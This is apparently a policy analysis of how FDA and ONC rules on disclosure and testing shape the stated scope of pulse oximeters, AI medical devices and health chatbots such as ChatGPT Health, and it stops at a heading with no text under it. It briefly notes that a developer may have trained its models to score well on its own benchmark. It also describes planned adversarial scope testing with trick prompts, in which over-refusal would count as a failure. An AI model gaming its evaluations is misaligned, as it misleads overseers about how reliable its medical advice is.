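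### Missed low oxygen in hospital patients

The first reports of the problem are nearly 40 years old, according to a critique by Lipnick, Ehie, Igaga and colleagues summarised in Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines*. The problem received much more attention after December 2020, when COVID-19 had filled hospitals with patients whose care depended on pulse oximeter readings.

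That month, *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (Sjoding et al., 2020) compared oximeter readings with arterial blood tests in adult hospital patients receiving extra oxygen. One group, at the University of Michigan, had 10,789 pairs of measurements from 1,333 white and 276 Black patients. A second group, from several hospitals, had 37,308 pairs from 7,342 white and 1,050 Black patients (Physician's Weekly, 2021).

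The researchers looked at oximeter readings between 92 and 96%, which would reassure many doctors, and counted how often the blood test showed a saturation below 88%. Doctors call low oxygen that the oximeter misses occult hypoxaemia. In Michigan, it occurred in 12% of measurements from Black patients and 4% of those from white patients, according to a summary by the Alliance for Pandemic Preparedness (2020). In the larger group, the rates were 17.0% (95% confidence interval 12.2 to 23.3) and 6.2% (5.4 to 7.1), according to JournalFeed's *Are Pulse Oximeters Inaccurate in Black Patients?*

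Later studies also found that oximeters missed low oxygen more often in Black patients than in white patients, though the gap was often smaller. *Association of Race With Pulse Oximetry Accuracy in Hospitalized Children* reports missed low oxygen in 9.6% of Black children's readings and 5.8% of white children's. A study of 26,603 intensive care patients by Henry and colleagues, listed in *A review of the effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy*, found rates of 6.2% for Black patients and 3.6% for white patients. *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients* found the difference on general wards too, using US veterans' hospital records from 2013 to 2019. It also found that even when an earlier blood test had agreed with the oximeter, a later normal reading was less likely to be right for a Black patient than for a white patient.

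These studies mostly sorted patients by race, which is an imprecise stand-in for skin colour. *Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry*, a laboratory study of one manufacturer's devices, raises another objection, that Sjoding and colleagues, like most others, pooled oximeters from several manufacturers and then drew conclusions about oximeters in general. The error is no smaller for the patients concerned, but if some manufacturers' oximeters are much better than others, the fault can be fixed, and hospitals need to know which to buy. FDA said in 2025 that some oximeters already on sale might meet its proposed new standard without major changes.

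### What FDA asked manufacturers to test

FDA's *Pulse Oximeters* (2013) recommended a small laboratory study that included a few people with dark skin. FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), a draft replacement, recommends a much larger study.

| | 2013 guidance | January 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | about 10 | 150 or more |
| People with dark skin | two, or 15% of the sample if that is more | at least 25% in the darkest of three groups |
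| How to classify skin | "darkly pigmented", with no set scale | a ten-shade colour scale plus an instrument reading |
| Accuracy test | error across the whole sample | error across the whole sample, plus a limit on the difference between skin groups |

An average over the whole sample can hide a large error in a small group. FDA measures accuracy by root mean square error, the square root of the average squared error. The draft requires a result below 3 percentage points. Suppose eight light-skinned volunteers each have an error of 2 points and two dark-skinned volunteers each have an error of 5. The combined figure is √((8 × 4 + 2 × 25) ÷ 10), or about 2.9, so the device passes.

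The draft closes this gap by requiring a direct comparison between the groups. The average errors in any two skin groups must differ by less than 1.5 percentage points where true saturation is above 85%, and by less than 3.5 points where it is between 70 and 85%. The manufacturer must also show that the result is unlikely to be due to chance, which is why the sample is larger. With 150 volunteers, at least 38 would be in the darkest group.

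A manufacturer that passes could print on the package that FDA-reviewed testing found comparable performance across "a wide variety of skin tones", and FDA would list the device on its website. For oximeters already on sale, FDA recommends that manufacturers collect and submit the same evidence, and it generally intends to answer within 30 days if only the label has changed. Manufacturers would not have to disclose on the label that a device has not been tested this way. The draft does recommend a warning that skin pigment may affect readings, but for every oximeter, including those that pass.

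Buyers would therefore have to draw their own conclusion from a missing statement, as the unraveling argument in the economics of disclosure assumes they do. That argument is more likely to hold here than in most markets, because hospitals employ people to compare equipment, and they could check FDA's list. Someone buying an oximeter in a pharmacy is less likely to notice that the statement is missing.

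The draft is still not final. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported on 2 October that finishing it was a second-tier FDA priority for fiscal year 2027. FDA finishes documents in that tier if it has the resources. The wait could be long, since the 2013 guidance took more than five and a half years to go from draft to final.

Manufacturers have objected to the cost. According to RAPS, a body for regulatory professionals, the trade association AdvaMed said that FDA had raised its testing expectations without sufficient rationale, and both AdvaMed and the Medical Device Manufacturers Association complained that the draft departs from the international standard. The second complaint is somewhat weaker now that the revised standard, ISO's *Medical electrical equipment* (2026), increases the number and diversity of volunteers, lowers the permitted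 error and requires manufacturers to measure the difference between skin groups. Lipnick and colleagues call the draft a great step forward but warn that it could have unintended consequences if FDA doesn't refine it.

### Silence first, then some testing

After 2013 most manufacturers left skin colour unmentioned rather than excluding dark-skinned patients from their stated scope. Researchers led from Johns Hopkins University searched the public summaries of oximeter clearances from 1996 to 2024 for 17 terms relating to race, ethnicity or skin colour. Sleep Review reports that only 25% of the summaries since 2016 contained any of these terms, up from 4.1% before the guidance. The search measures disclosure better than testing, because a company could have tested dark-skinned volunteers and left them out of the summary, or mentioned skin colour without testing enough people. Even so, the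 guidance, which recommended only two dark-skinned volunteers, seems to have had a weak effect.

An oximeter labelled "not for dark skin" would have been hard to sell, because a hospital can't easily keep one device for light-skinned patients and another for everyone else. The label would also have attracted lawsuits. As in the earlier example of the transcription company, the exclusion's effect on sales depends on how many buyers heed it, and here too many would have done so for it to be profitable. Manufacturers could instead keep the general claim to measure blood oxygen, which FDA describes as the typical label, and nothing forced them to qualify it.

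More recently, some manufacturers have tested more widely and advertised it. In June 2026 Medtronic announced that FDA had cleared a new oximeter system after clinical studies with participants "across the full range of skin tones", and mentioned the new ISO standard in the same announcement. Philips followed in July with a reusable sensor. Pennic (2026), in *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor*, reports that its error was 1.6% across diverse skin tones. That is well below the 3% limit, but the figure is for the whole sample, so it doesn't show how much the groups differ.

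These two products are examples of earned coverage, and both arrived before FDA finalized its draft. The draft may have contributed, since a company designing a sensor in 2025 could see what FDA was likely to ask for. The ISO standard, the publicity after 2020 and the chance to win business from rivals may also have contributed. Because all of these encouraged the same result, the two clearances aren't enough to isolate the draft's effect.

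The draft's evidence requirements are easier to avoid for children. An oximeter intended for children under 12 needs further evidence, including arterial blood samples from children in the relevant age range, because the sensor fits their fingers and feet differently. A manufacturer can avoid this work by labelling the device only for patients 12 and older, but would need a new 510(k) to add younger children later.

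### Oximeters sold for wellness or sport

The largest gap in the draft is that its coverage depends on what the manufacturer says the oximeter is for. It applies to oximeters "intended for medical purposes" but not to those sold for general wellness, sport or aviation. FDA does not review these other products before sale because it does not consider them intended for diagnosing or treating disease. They include many of the oximeters people buy in pharmacies or online, as Healthcare Dive pointed out when the draft appeared.

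A company that sells an oximeter for medical use needs FDA clearance and, once the draft is final, will probably need a study with 150 volunteers. It could sell nearly the same hardware to hikers and people curious about their health without either. A more demanding testing standard for medical oximeters makes the wellness label more attractive, which may be an unintended effect of the draft.

According to FDA, medical oximeters undergo clinical testing to confirm their accuracy. Wellness oximeters have no such review, so buyers have no FDA-checked figure for their accuracy, either overall or by skin tone. Some may still be accurate. There seems to be no reliable count of how many people use them when ill, though someone with pneumonia at home could understandably look at a number labelled "oxygen". FDA's draft acknowledges one medical use, in which a wellness oximeter function supplies readings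 to separate software that alerts the user to a possible episode of sleep apnoea (interrupted breathing during sleep). FDA may take the oximeter into account when it reviews that software.

Selling an oximeter as a wellness product comes closer to a paper exclusion than anything manufacturers did about skin colour, because the company can still sell the device without testing it. But wellness oximeters were on sale well before FDA's January 2025 draft guidance, so the draft didn't create the category. FDA's product codes separate medical from wellness oximeters, so researchers could check whether stricter guidance causes narrowing by seeing whether companies move new models from medical to wellness codes after the guidance becomes final. To help buyers, FDA recommends that packages for medical oximeters state prominently that they are for medical purposes.

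### AI-enabled devices

An AI-enabled device uses software that has learned from data, such as a program that marks possible strokes on a brain scan. FDA's public list had 903 of these devices by August 2024, according to *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (2025). Most read medical images. The software can fail on kinds of patient that were rare in its training data, so it helps to know which patients it was tested on. FDA publishes a summary of the evidence when it authorises a device, and several research groups have searched these summaries for that information.

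*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) covers 691 devices cleared from 1995 to 2023 and found "demographic characteristics" for only 31 of them (4.5%). This figure apparently counts devices with information on race, because the paper sorts all 31 by the share of participants from racial or ethnic minorities. It is close to the result of another study of almost the same devices, described in *Artificial intelligence in cardiology*, which found information on race in 3.6% of summaries and some demographic data in about 22%.

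Disclosure seems to be improving. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (2025) examined the 168 devices that the FDA authorised in 2024. The summaries gave the sex of test patients for 43.5% of the devices and their race or ethnicity for only 15.5%. Different researchers made the earlier and later counts by different methods, so the size of the improvement is uncertain, but method alone probably doesn't explain a rise from about 4% to 15.5%.

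A description of the test patients is also less useful than results for each group. If a summary shows that 12% of the patients were Black, a hospital still doesn't know whether the software missed more of their strokes than other patients'. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (2026) covers 545 published validation studies of radiology products. Researchers gave patient numbers by age, sex or race in 392 of them (72%), but gave both those numbers and the product's performance for the same groups in only 77 (14%). One chest X-ray product, Lunit Insight CXR, accounted for 16 of the 83 studies with any subgroup results. Its manufacturer and users have shown that subgroup analysis is feasible, at least for a widely studied product.

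There is less evidence on children. The review of 2024 authorisations identified an indication for paediatric use in 30 of the 168 devices, or 17.9%. The other 138 must either have been limited to adults or have had no stated paediatric use, and the count doesn't separate the two. The difference matters to radiologists because only an adults-only label would warn them that a device isn't meant for children. The 17.9% may also be too high. US device law counts patients up to 21 as paediatric, so a reviewer who followed that definition could include a device meant for people over 18.

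Limiting a device to adults may be reasonable. A child's chest X-ray looks different from an adult's, so software trained on adults might do badly on it, and some of the diseases these products are meant to detect rarely occur in children. The counts don't show whether hospitals run the software on children anyway, as doctors did with untested drugs. They also don't show whether any manufacturer used to cover children and then stopped, so they offer no evidence that disclosure made manufacturers narrow their scope. For race, at least, manufacturers usually responded to weak disclosure expectations by disclosing nothing.

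### A duty to test after sale

FDA took a different approach with DermaSensor, a handheld device that shines light on a mole or other lesion and uses an algorithm to classify it. FDA authorised it in January 2024 through the De Novo route, which is for devices with no equivalent on the market. Innolitics' *DEN230008* (2024) reproduces the authorisation text, which limits the device to physicians who are not trained in diagnosing skin cancer. They may use it as a second check on a lesion they already find suspicious, but not to confirm a diagnosis.

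Skin colour made testing difficult because skin cancer is much rarer in people with dark skin, so even a large study will include few of their cancers. If a device flags all five cancers in a group, its true detection rate could still plausibly be as low as 55%, whereas flagging 50 out of 50 would raise that lower bound to about 94%. Five months before the authorisation, DermaSensor (2023) had presented what it called promising results across skin types from a study of over 1,000 patients.

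FDA evidently did not think this settled the question. It required the company to test the device further after it went on sale, in patients representative of the US population, including groups poorly represented in earlier testing (*FDA Gives Nod to Marketing DermaSensor for Skin Lesion Evaluation*, Practical Dermatology). FDA could instead have confined the label to light skin. That would have been honest, but it would have left dark-skinned patients, who already risk a late diagnosis because doctors don't expect the disease, without a tool that might help them. FDA could also have delayed the device for everyone until enough cases had accumulated.

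The drawback is that doctors use the device on these patients before anyone knows how well it works for them. The arrangement resembles the deferred studies of drugs in children, many of which companies finished late or not at all. The value of the arrangement depends on DermaSensor finishing the study and on FDA changing the label if the results are poor.

### Whether warnings changed treatment

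Nobody seems to have measured whether a stated limit on oximeters changed who received care. The closest thing to such a limit was FDA's February 2021 warning to patients and health care providers that skin pigment, poor circulation and nail polish can affect accuracy. On its page for the public, *Pulse Oximeters*, FDA still advises people at home not to rely on the device alone.

Research on harm has examined the faulty readings, not the warning. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, a systematic review, concludes that patients whose low oxygen was missed fare worse than others, and finds suggestive evidence that, among them, Black patients receive poorer treatment than white patients. It judges the evidence insufficient for firm conclusions because the studies are few and differ in their methods.

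The warning may have had little effect because it is hard to act on. A doctor who reads that pigment "may" affect accuracy can't correct for it by subtracting three points, because the error varies from person to person. Sjoding and colleagues stress that not every Black patient with a reading of 92 to 96% had low oxygen. The doctor can order an arterial blood test, but not every hour for every patient, and the hospital probably has no other make of oximeter to try.

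Researchers could still measure the effect of FDA's February 2021 warning. They could take Black and white patients with the same oximeter reading and compare how often doctors ordered an arterial blood test, or started oxygen, before and after it. The pandemic would complicate the comparison, and so would the publication of Sjoding's results two months earlier, because many doctors would have read about them whether or not they saw the warning.

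## Health chatbots labelled as not for diagnosis

Companies that sell wellness oximeters avoid FDA review by stating a non-medical purpose for them, and a software company can do the same. In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which uses a person's medical records to answer their questions, and said it was "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". Under American law, whether a product is a medical device depends largely on its intended use, so a company that leaves diagnosis out of its stated scope may also avoid FDA review. Here the pressure to exclude a use comes from a testing mandate that applies only to products with certain purposes, not from a disclosure mandate.

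### How a product becomes a medical device

US law counts a product as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat, cure or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body. A program that adds up carbohydrates is therefore a device if it is meant for setting a diabetic's insulin dose, but not if it is meant for a recipe site. The maker of a device may need the FDA's permission to sell it, and must follow quality rules and report serious injuries.

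Makers have a reason to disclaim medical purposes, so FDA doesn't have to accept their disclaimers and can consider other evidence, such as a product's design. In its explanation of the 2021 rule on intended use, quoted in Sidley's *Five Ways FDA's New Final Rule on Intended Use Could Affect Consumer* (2021), FDA adds that design can help determine whether a product is a device at all.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations, FDA may also infer that a company intends a use it neither labels nor advertises if the company offers the product knowing that people use it that way. The protection for off-label use covers only devices that FDA has authorised or exempted from premarket notification, and only use by health care providers, so it wouldn't help the maker of a chatbot that FDA has never reviewed and that people use on themselves. But FDA doesn't have to infer intent from known use.

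In 2016 Congress removed two relevant kinds of software from the definition of a medical device. One is software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. The other helps health professionals make decisions and lets them check the reasons for its recommendations. The FDA revised its guidance on both on 6 January 2026, the day before OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health.

### What the January 2026 guidance changed

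The FDA issued both documents without asking for public comment. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls this unusual for changes of this size. The FDA's commissioner said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" in artificial intelligence.

FDA does not intend to examine low-risk products sold only for purposes such as fitness, sleep or stress management, under its *General Wellness* (2026). The revision lets more wearables qualify. A wristband that estimates blood pressure with an optical sensor can be a wellness product if its maker intends the figure solely for wellness and has validated it. One of FDA's examples is a wearable for elite athletes that monitors lactate and haemoglobin and carries a disclaimer that it is not for diagnosing any condition.

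That disclaimer helps the product qualify, but would not be enough by itself. A product falls outside the policy if its advertising, user interface or functions recommend specific clinical action, guide treatment or refer to diagnostic thresholds. A device labelled "for wellness only" would therefore not qualify if it told users how much medicine to take. References to particular diseases also disqualify a product, except in general claims such as that exercise may help reduce the risk of high blood pressure.

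The validation requirement makes some makers test before they can use the exemption, but they can do the testing themselves, and FDA does not review the results before sale. FDA also says that being covered by the policy does not mean a product has been shown to be safe or effective.

The policy could also make a product less helpful to someone who is ill. If a wristband estimates a user's blood pressure at 190 over 120, it can suggest that seeing a health professional may be helpful, but it can't name a disease, call the reading abnormal or give a clinical threshold. The user might reasonably conclude that there is no hurry. The FDA presumably doesn't want products it hasn't reviewed to issue medical alarms, which is sensible if the alarms are often wrong, but here the maker keeps its exemption by telling the user less.

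The guidance on software for professionals, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which FDA reissued on 29 January, explains the four conditions for staying outside the device definition:

- The software does not analyse medical images, or signals such as heart traces.
- It works from medical information of the kind doctors ordinarily discuss, such as a lab result or a clinical guideline.
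- It supports a professional's judgement and does not replace it.
- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation.

FDA's 2022 guidance on clinical decision support software drew complaints that the agency had added conditions with no basis in the statute, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). FDA now says it will not enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. For example, a program could suggest one antibiotic for a doctor to consider, based on the patient's symptoms and history. FDA would still regulate a program that predicts a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours, because it thinks doctors making urgent decisions are unlikely to have time to check the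 program's reasoning.

The fourth condition depends heavily on disclosure. FDA recommends that the developer name the intended patients, describe the data behind the software and summarise the validation results, so that a doctor can see which groups it has not been tested on. A developer that never tested its program on children could tell doctors so and sell it without FDA review, provided it met the other conditions. Disclosure partly replaces a testing requirement, which is easier to defend when the reader is a doctor who can judge whether the gap matters for a particular patient.

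A chatbot for the public cannot use this exemption because Congress limited it to software for professionals. FDA states that software giving recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device, although the agency may choose under other policies not to enforce the requirements. Honigman's *FDA's Recent Updates to General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Policies* argues that the January documents were not the wholesale revisions some commentators had described. That seems right for chatbots, since neither document created an exemption for medical advice to patients.

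### ChatGPT Health from launch to wider release

According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), over 230 million people a week were already asking ChatGPT about health and wellness. ChatGPT Health let users connect medical records and apps such as Apple Health, and kept the resulting conversations in a separate space. OpenAI said the product would support medical care, not replace it. The table compares the functions OpenAI advertised with the FDA's wellness policy.

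| Advertised function | How it fits the wellness policy |
|---|---|
| Advice on diet and workouts | Fits, if the aim is general fitness or a healthy weight |
| Comparing insurance options | Has no medical purpose |
| Preparing for a doctor's appointment | Unclear, since the conversation will often concern a particular disease |
| Meal ideas for people taking GLP-1 drugs, which treat diabetes and obesity | Unclear, because managing weight is a wellness purpose but treating obesity is not |
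| Explaining recent lab results | Hard to do without mentioning diseases or diagnostic thresholds |
| Judging how urgently to encourage a visit to a clinician | Close to recommending clinical action, which the policy excludes |

OpenAI could defend some uses without relying on the wellness policy, for example by arguing that explaining a cholesterol result is general education with no diagnostic purpose. But a person who uploads a blood test and asks what is wrong with them is asking for something close to a diagnosis, and the product has the records it needs to attempt one.

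OpenAI first offered ChatGPT Health to a small group from a waiting list. It excluded users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, without giving a reason in the announcement. Unlike the exclusion of diagnosis, this one was enforced, since people there could not get access.

Later in 2026, OpenAI opened the feature to users across the United States. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health* reports that more than 300 million people a week were by then asking ChatGPT health questions, about 30% more than in January. OpenAI executives repeated that ChatGPT was not for diagnosis or treatment.

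OpenAI had originally separated health conversations from the main chat, but more than 70% of early users continued to discuss their health in the main chat. The company therefore let ChatGPT use their connected records there too, with their permission. It kept the exclusion of diagnosis, although users could ignore that just as easily.

We can't tell from the growth in users how many people ignore the disclaimer, because questions about recipes and sleep count toward the 300 million and OpenAI has not published how many people seek a diagnosis. But given the total, the disclaimer probably doesn't stop many people from asking about health at all.

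### A policy change that left the model alone

Before the launch, OpenAI's stated scope already differed from what its product did. In October 2025, the company's revised usage policies barred tailored advice that requires a licence, such as medical or legal advice, unless a licensed professional was appropriately involved. Some people took this to mean that ChatGPT would stop answering medical questions. OpenAI replied that the model's behaviour had not changed and that the restriction was not new.

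Taken literally, the policy forbids a common use of ChatGPT. Someone who types in their symptoms and asks what to do is seeking tailored advice, usually with no doctor involved. ChatGPT continued to answer such questions. About ten weeks later, OpenAI announced a product whose main attraction was that it tailored answers to the user's records.

OpenAI's policy revision fits the description of a paper exclusion well, but it is poor evidence that a law led the company to narrow its stated scope. OpenAI's earlier policies contained a similar restriction on tailored medical advice, and no new disclosure mandate prompted the revision. The episode does show that a developer can rewrite a restriction without changing the product. Anyone who measured safety by comparing versions of the policy would have recorded a change, even though users experienced none.

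Meanwhile, warnings became rare in the answers themselves. In 2025, Sonali Sharma, Ahmed Alaa and Roxana Daneshjou compared models released between 2022 and 2025, using 500 medical questions and 1,500 medical images. They searched the answers for statements that the model was no substitute for a professional. These disclaimers appeared in 26.3% of answers to the questions in 2022 and just under 1% in 2025. For the images, the share fell from 19.6% in 2023 to about 1% in 2025.

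Patients read the chatbot's answers but probably never read the usage policy. The disclaimer has therefore largely disappeared from where it could change what patients do, and remains in documents that regulators and lawyers read. The developers may have had good reasons to drop it from answers, since people stop noticing a warning that comes with every reply, and newer models make fewer mistakes. A search for set phrases also misses useful caution such as "Go to hospital now", which contains no disclaimer but may protect the user better than one.

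### Tests of the advice

Whether people need the warning depends on how good the advice is. Much of the concern is about triage, or deciding how urgently someone needs care. In a *Nature Medicine* study, researchers at Mount Sinai in New York tested ChatGPT Health soon after its launch. Clinicians wrote 60 cases, and the researchers collected 960 answers by varying details such as the patient's race or whether a friend played down the symptoms.

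When doctors considered a case an emergency, ChatGPT Health recommended less urgent care than it should have 52% of the time. It recognised stroke and severe allergic reactions but did worse where the danger was less obvious. In some cases of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acid in the blood, it advised seeing a doctor within a day or two. The 960 answers came from only 60 cases, so the 52% figure is based on fairly few distinct emergencies. Written cases may also differ from what frightened people type.

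OpenAI's figures are far better than the Mount Sinai researchers' results. Ashley Alexander, its vice president for health products, told reporters at the wider release that its latest models correctly recommended emergency care more than 99% of the time and avoided recommending it needlessly 99% of the time, according to Fierce Healthcare. The gap is too large to be due to chance. OpenAI's figures are for newer models than those researchers could have tested, and they come from its own cases. Without an independent test of the newer models, it is impossible to tell how much of the gap reflects better advice and how much easier cases.

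Even 99% leaves many errors at this scale. Suppose one in every thousand of the 300 million weekly users describes a real emergency to ChatGPT. Of those 300,000 emergencies, the model would miss up to 3,000 a week, or 156,000 at the Mount Sinai error rate. If it also sent 1% of everyone else to hospital needlessly, that would be about 3 million people, or ten unnecessary visits for each emergency. That estimate is surely too high, because some requests, such as those for recipes, are unlikely to lead to a hospital visit, but it shows why OpenAI has to measure both missed emergencies and needless referrals.

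OpenAI says that more than 260 physicians from 60 countries gave feedback on model outputs over 600,000 times in two years. The company also built HealthBench, a test that scores answers against criteria written by physicians, including whether the model refers people to care when it should. According to Fierce Healthcare, OpenAI said that every GPT-5.6 model beat GPT-5.5 on a harder version for professional tasks. OpenAI chose the criteria and trained the models, so it may partly have trained them to do well on its own test. Even so, the feedback and testing probably prevented some bad advice.

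A company can test a use and still disclaim it. OpenAI excludes diagnosis from its stated scope, but it tests the model on recognising emergencies, which is close to diagnosis, and tries to fix what fails. That is much of the work a company would do before adding diagnosis to its scope. The device rules can explain why OpenAI still leaves it out. If OpenAI said that its product could reliably tell a heart attack from indigestion, it would be describing a medical device and might have to prove the claim to the FDA. By testing without making the claim, it can improve the product and decide for itself when the evidence is good enough.

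### Is ChatGPT Health legally a device?

Quincy Martin and Alex Peile of Harvard argue in the Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* that health chatbots labelled as not for diagnosis are still medical devices under the law. One function intended for diagnosis is enough to bring a product under FDA's authority, even if its other functions only encourage healthy living. OpenAI knows that people ask about their symptoms. If it hasn't built guardrails to stop them using the product for diagnosis, Martin and Peile reason, their absence is part of the design, and FDA may infer intent from design.

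Martin and Peile also say that FDA can use any "other relevant source" of evidence, a phrase that does not appear in the current rule. They don't need the phrase, because the rule names design and known use directly. A more serious difficulty is that they infer intent from a failure to prevent a use. A search engine doesn't stop people from looking up a lump on their neck, and few would call it a medical device. They answer that ChatGPT Health differs from older websites such as WebMD because it applies medical knowledge to the user's own records, which makes the result look like a judgement about that person.

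OpenAI could cite the 2002 judgment on drugs for children, in which Judge Kennedy refused to treat a foreseeable use as one that the label suggested. But he was interpreting a different provision, and the device rule expressly allows known use as evidence. OpenAI's advertising is probably better evidence against it than missing guardrails are, because inviting people to connect their medical records and have their lab results explained goes further than failing to stop them. FDA could make a reasonable case on those facts, though it might not win.

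OpenAI's reply is mostly about access to care. Alexander told reporters that the average American doctor's appointment lasts less than 15 minutes and patients often have to interpret their medical information alone. When she was asked about a lawsuit from a Florida man who says advice he received delayed his treatment, she said that not everyone has equal access to good or timely care and hundreds of millions of people already look for health information online. Much of what they want is an explanation, and people who understand their test results may ask their doctor better questions.

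Regulation could reduce that access. A product like this might take years to get through the FDA, and in the meantime OpenAI could block medical questions, which would be an enforced exclusion. People without a doctor would lose the most. Martin and Peile worry about the same people relying on chatbots, because someone who can't easily afford an appointment has a strong financial incentive to believe a chatbot that says nothing is wrong.

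Which side is right depends on what users would otherwise have done. False reassurance harms someone who was about to see a doctor, but someone who would have seen nobody may be better off with advice that is usually right. Neither OpenAI's evaluations, which score answers, nor the Mount Sinai test measured whether people got care sooner or later. It would be more informative to give some people a chatbot, leave others to their usual sources and record how many in each group got the right care in time.

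### What FDA did in 2026

FDA doesn't appear to have taken action against ChatGPT Health. Two days after the launch, McCarty (2026) wrote in *OpenAI's GPT Health nudges AI closer to FDA regulatory divide* that generative AI had largely escaped FDA regulation. On 18 August FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and asked for comments by 19 October. FDA stressed that the paper was not guidance and changed no policy.

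FDA's discussion paper proposes judging risk by how far the software directs or takes action and how much harm a wrong output could do. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives some of FDA's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy carries little risk, but telling someone with chest pain whether to go to hospital carries a lot, even though the software only supplies information. FDA might also rate a product for patients as riskier than one for doctors, because patients are less able to spot a mistake.

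FDA also doubts that disclaimers do much to change what an output is. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that adding "talk to your doctor" may not make advice less directive. Avoiding words like "should" or "recommend" doesn't make it less directive either. A conversation can begin with general facts and drift into instructions, so FDA is asking how to assess the whole exchange. If FDA assessed outputs this way, developers would gain less from careful wording.

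FDA is also considering a test of whether a device stays within its stated scope in practice. Innolitics reports that testers would try to push the software outside its limits through trick prompts, emotional pressure or a long conversation. Refusing too much would also count as a failure, which would discourage developers from making a product safe by having it refuse every difficult question.

These ideas would apply only to software that already counts as a device. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that FDA did not say which functions make software a device, which is the question that matters most for ChatGPT Health. Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years. For earlier kinds of AI, FDA published a discussion paper in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and key guidance came years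 later.

In comments to FDA, groups representing health care providers asked the agency to make developers responsible for the safety of these devices, arguing that developers are best placed to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supported the two-part view of risk but warned that badly judged rules could delay patients' access to useful tools (*Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework*, 2026). It also asked FDA to keep the framework from covering software that does not legally count as a device. FDA had received hundreds of comments by early November and planned to develop a policy (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*).

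After the August paper, a health department spokesperson told MedTech Dive that FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with some AI but none that used generative AI. Innolitics disagrees, citing FDA's December 2025 clearance of a product from UpDoc. The dispute may be over definitions, because Innolitics describes the product as a conversational front end, with decisions determined by a fixed protocol. Either way, developers have no obvious precedent for getting a general health chatbot through review.

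That uncertainty influences which products companies choose to build. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer who advises on device regulation, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools in health care were "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". She said developers were concentrating on administrative work and other functions that don't trigger device rules, and would wait until FDA explained what evidence it wanted, because nobody wanted to go first. This is one lawyer's impression, not a count of products, but it describes companies limiting what they build as well as what they claim. A developer of a general chatbot can avoid limiting what it builds, because the same model that helps with a shopping list will also answer a question about chest pain.

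## Legally required model cards in American hospital software

The FDA recommends, but does not require, that developers of software for doctors describe the data behind it and summarise how they validated it. In January 2024 the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), another part of the US health department, made similar disclosures compulsory for predictive tools in hospital record systems. ONC runs the federal certification programme for electronic health records. Vendors don't have to seek certification, but hospitals rely on certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes, so a vendor without certification would struggle to sell to them.

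ONC's HTI-1 rule applies to tools that learn from data, such as a sepsis alert or a score for a patient's risk of being readmitted soon. Developers had until the end of 2024 to supply "source attributes", which ONC also calls an AI model card, for these tools. In October 2026 ONC finalised another rule, HTI-5, which removes the requirement from 28 December, almost exactly two years after that deadline.

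### Fields a developer can mark unavailable

HTI-1 (Federal Register, 2024) lists 31 fields for a predictive tool, and the developer must fill in about two thirds of them. These include the intended use, the intended patients and users, and the tool's role in the decision, such as whether it informs or replaces a doctor's judgement. Under "cautioned out-of-scope use", the developer describes the tasks, situations or populations for which it warns against using the tool, along with known risks and limitations.

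The developer must also describe whose records it used to train the tool and what it did to make the output fair. It must report the tool's validity (how accurate it is) and fairness (how evenly it performs across groups of patients). The test data can come from the same source as the training data. ONC set no minimum score and let the developer choose the measures.

For the remaining third, the developer may state that the information is not available. These items include the whole description of external validation (testing on data from somewhere else), validity and fairness in external data, studies of whether the tool improved patients' health, results from the hospital's own patients, and the schedule for updating the tool.

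Users must be able to reach a plain-language version of the card through the software, either on screen or through a link, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024). ONC's *Decision support interventions* explains that a vendor that supplies another company's tool as part of a certified product must also supply the card. For a tool that a hospital builds or obtains separately, the vendor only has to provide somewhere to record the information.

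A developer that lists children among a tool's intended patients has to describe how well the training data represent them, and hospitals will expect to see results for them. The developer can avoid both by cautioning against use in children. It doesn't even need to exclude different types of hospital. It can give the intended patients as "adults in hospital", mark external validation as unavailable and sell the tool anywhere in the country.

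The option also gives developers the incentive to learn less that Dranove and Jin describe, because they have to report a bad result if they run an outside test but can write "not available" if they never run one.

The public summaries of oximeters could leave out skin colour without anyone noticing. HTI-1 improves on them in one respect, by requiring the developer to disclose such gaps. A careful buyer can then treat "not available" as a reason to ask for a test or a lower price.

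### A card for a sepsis alert

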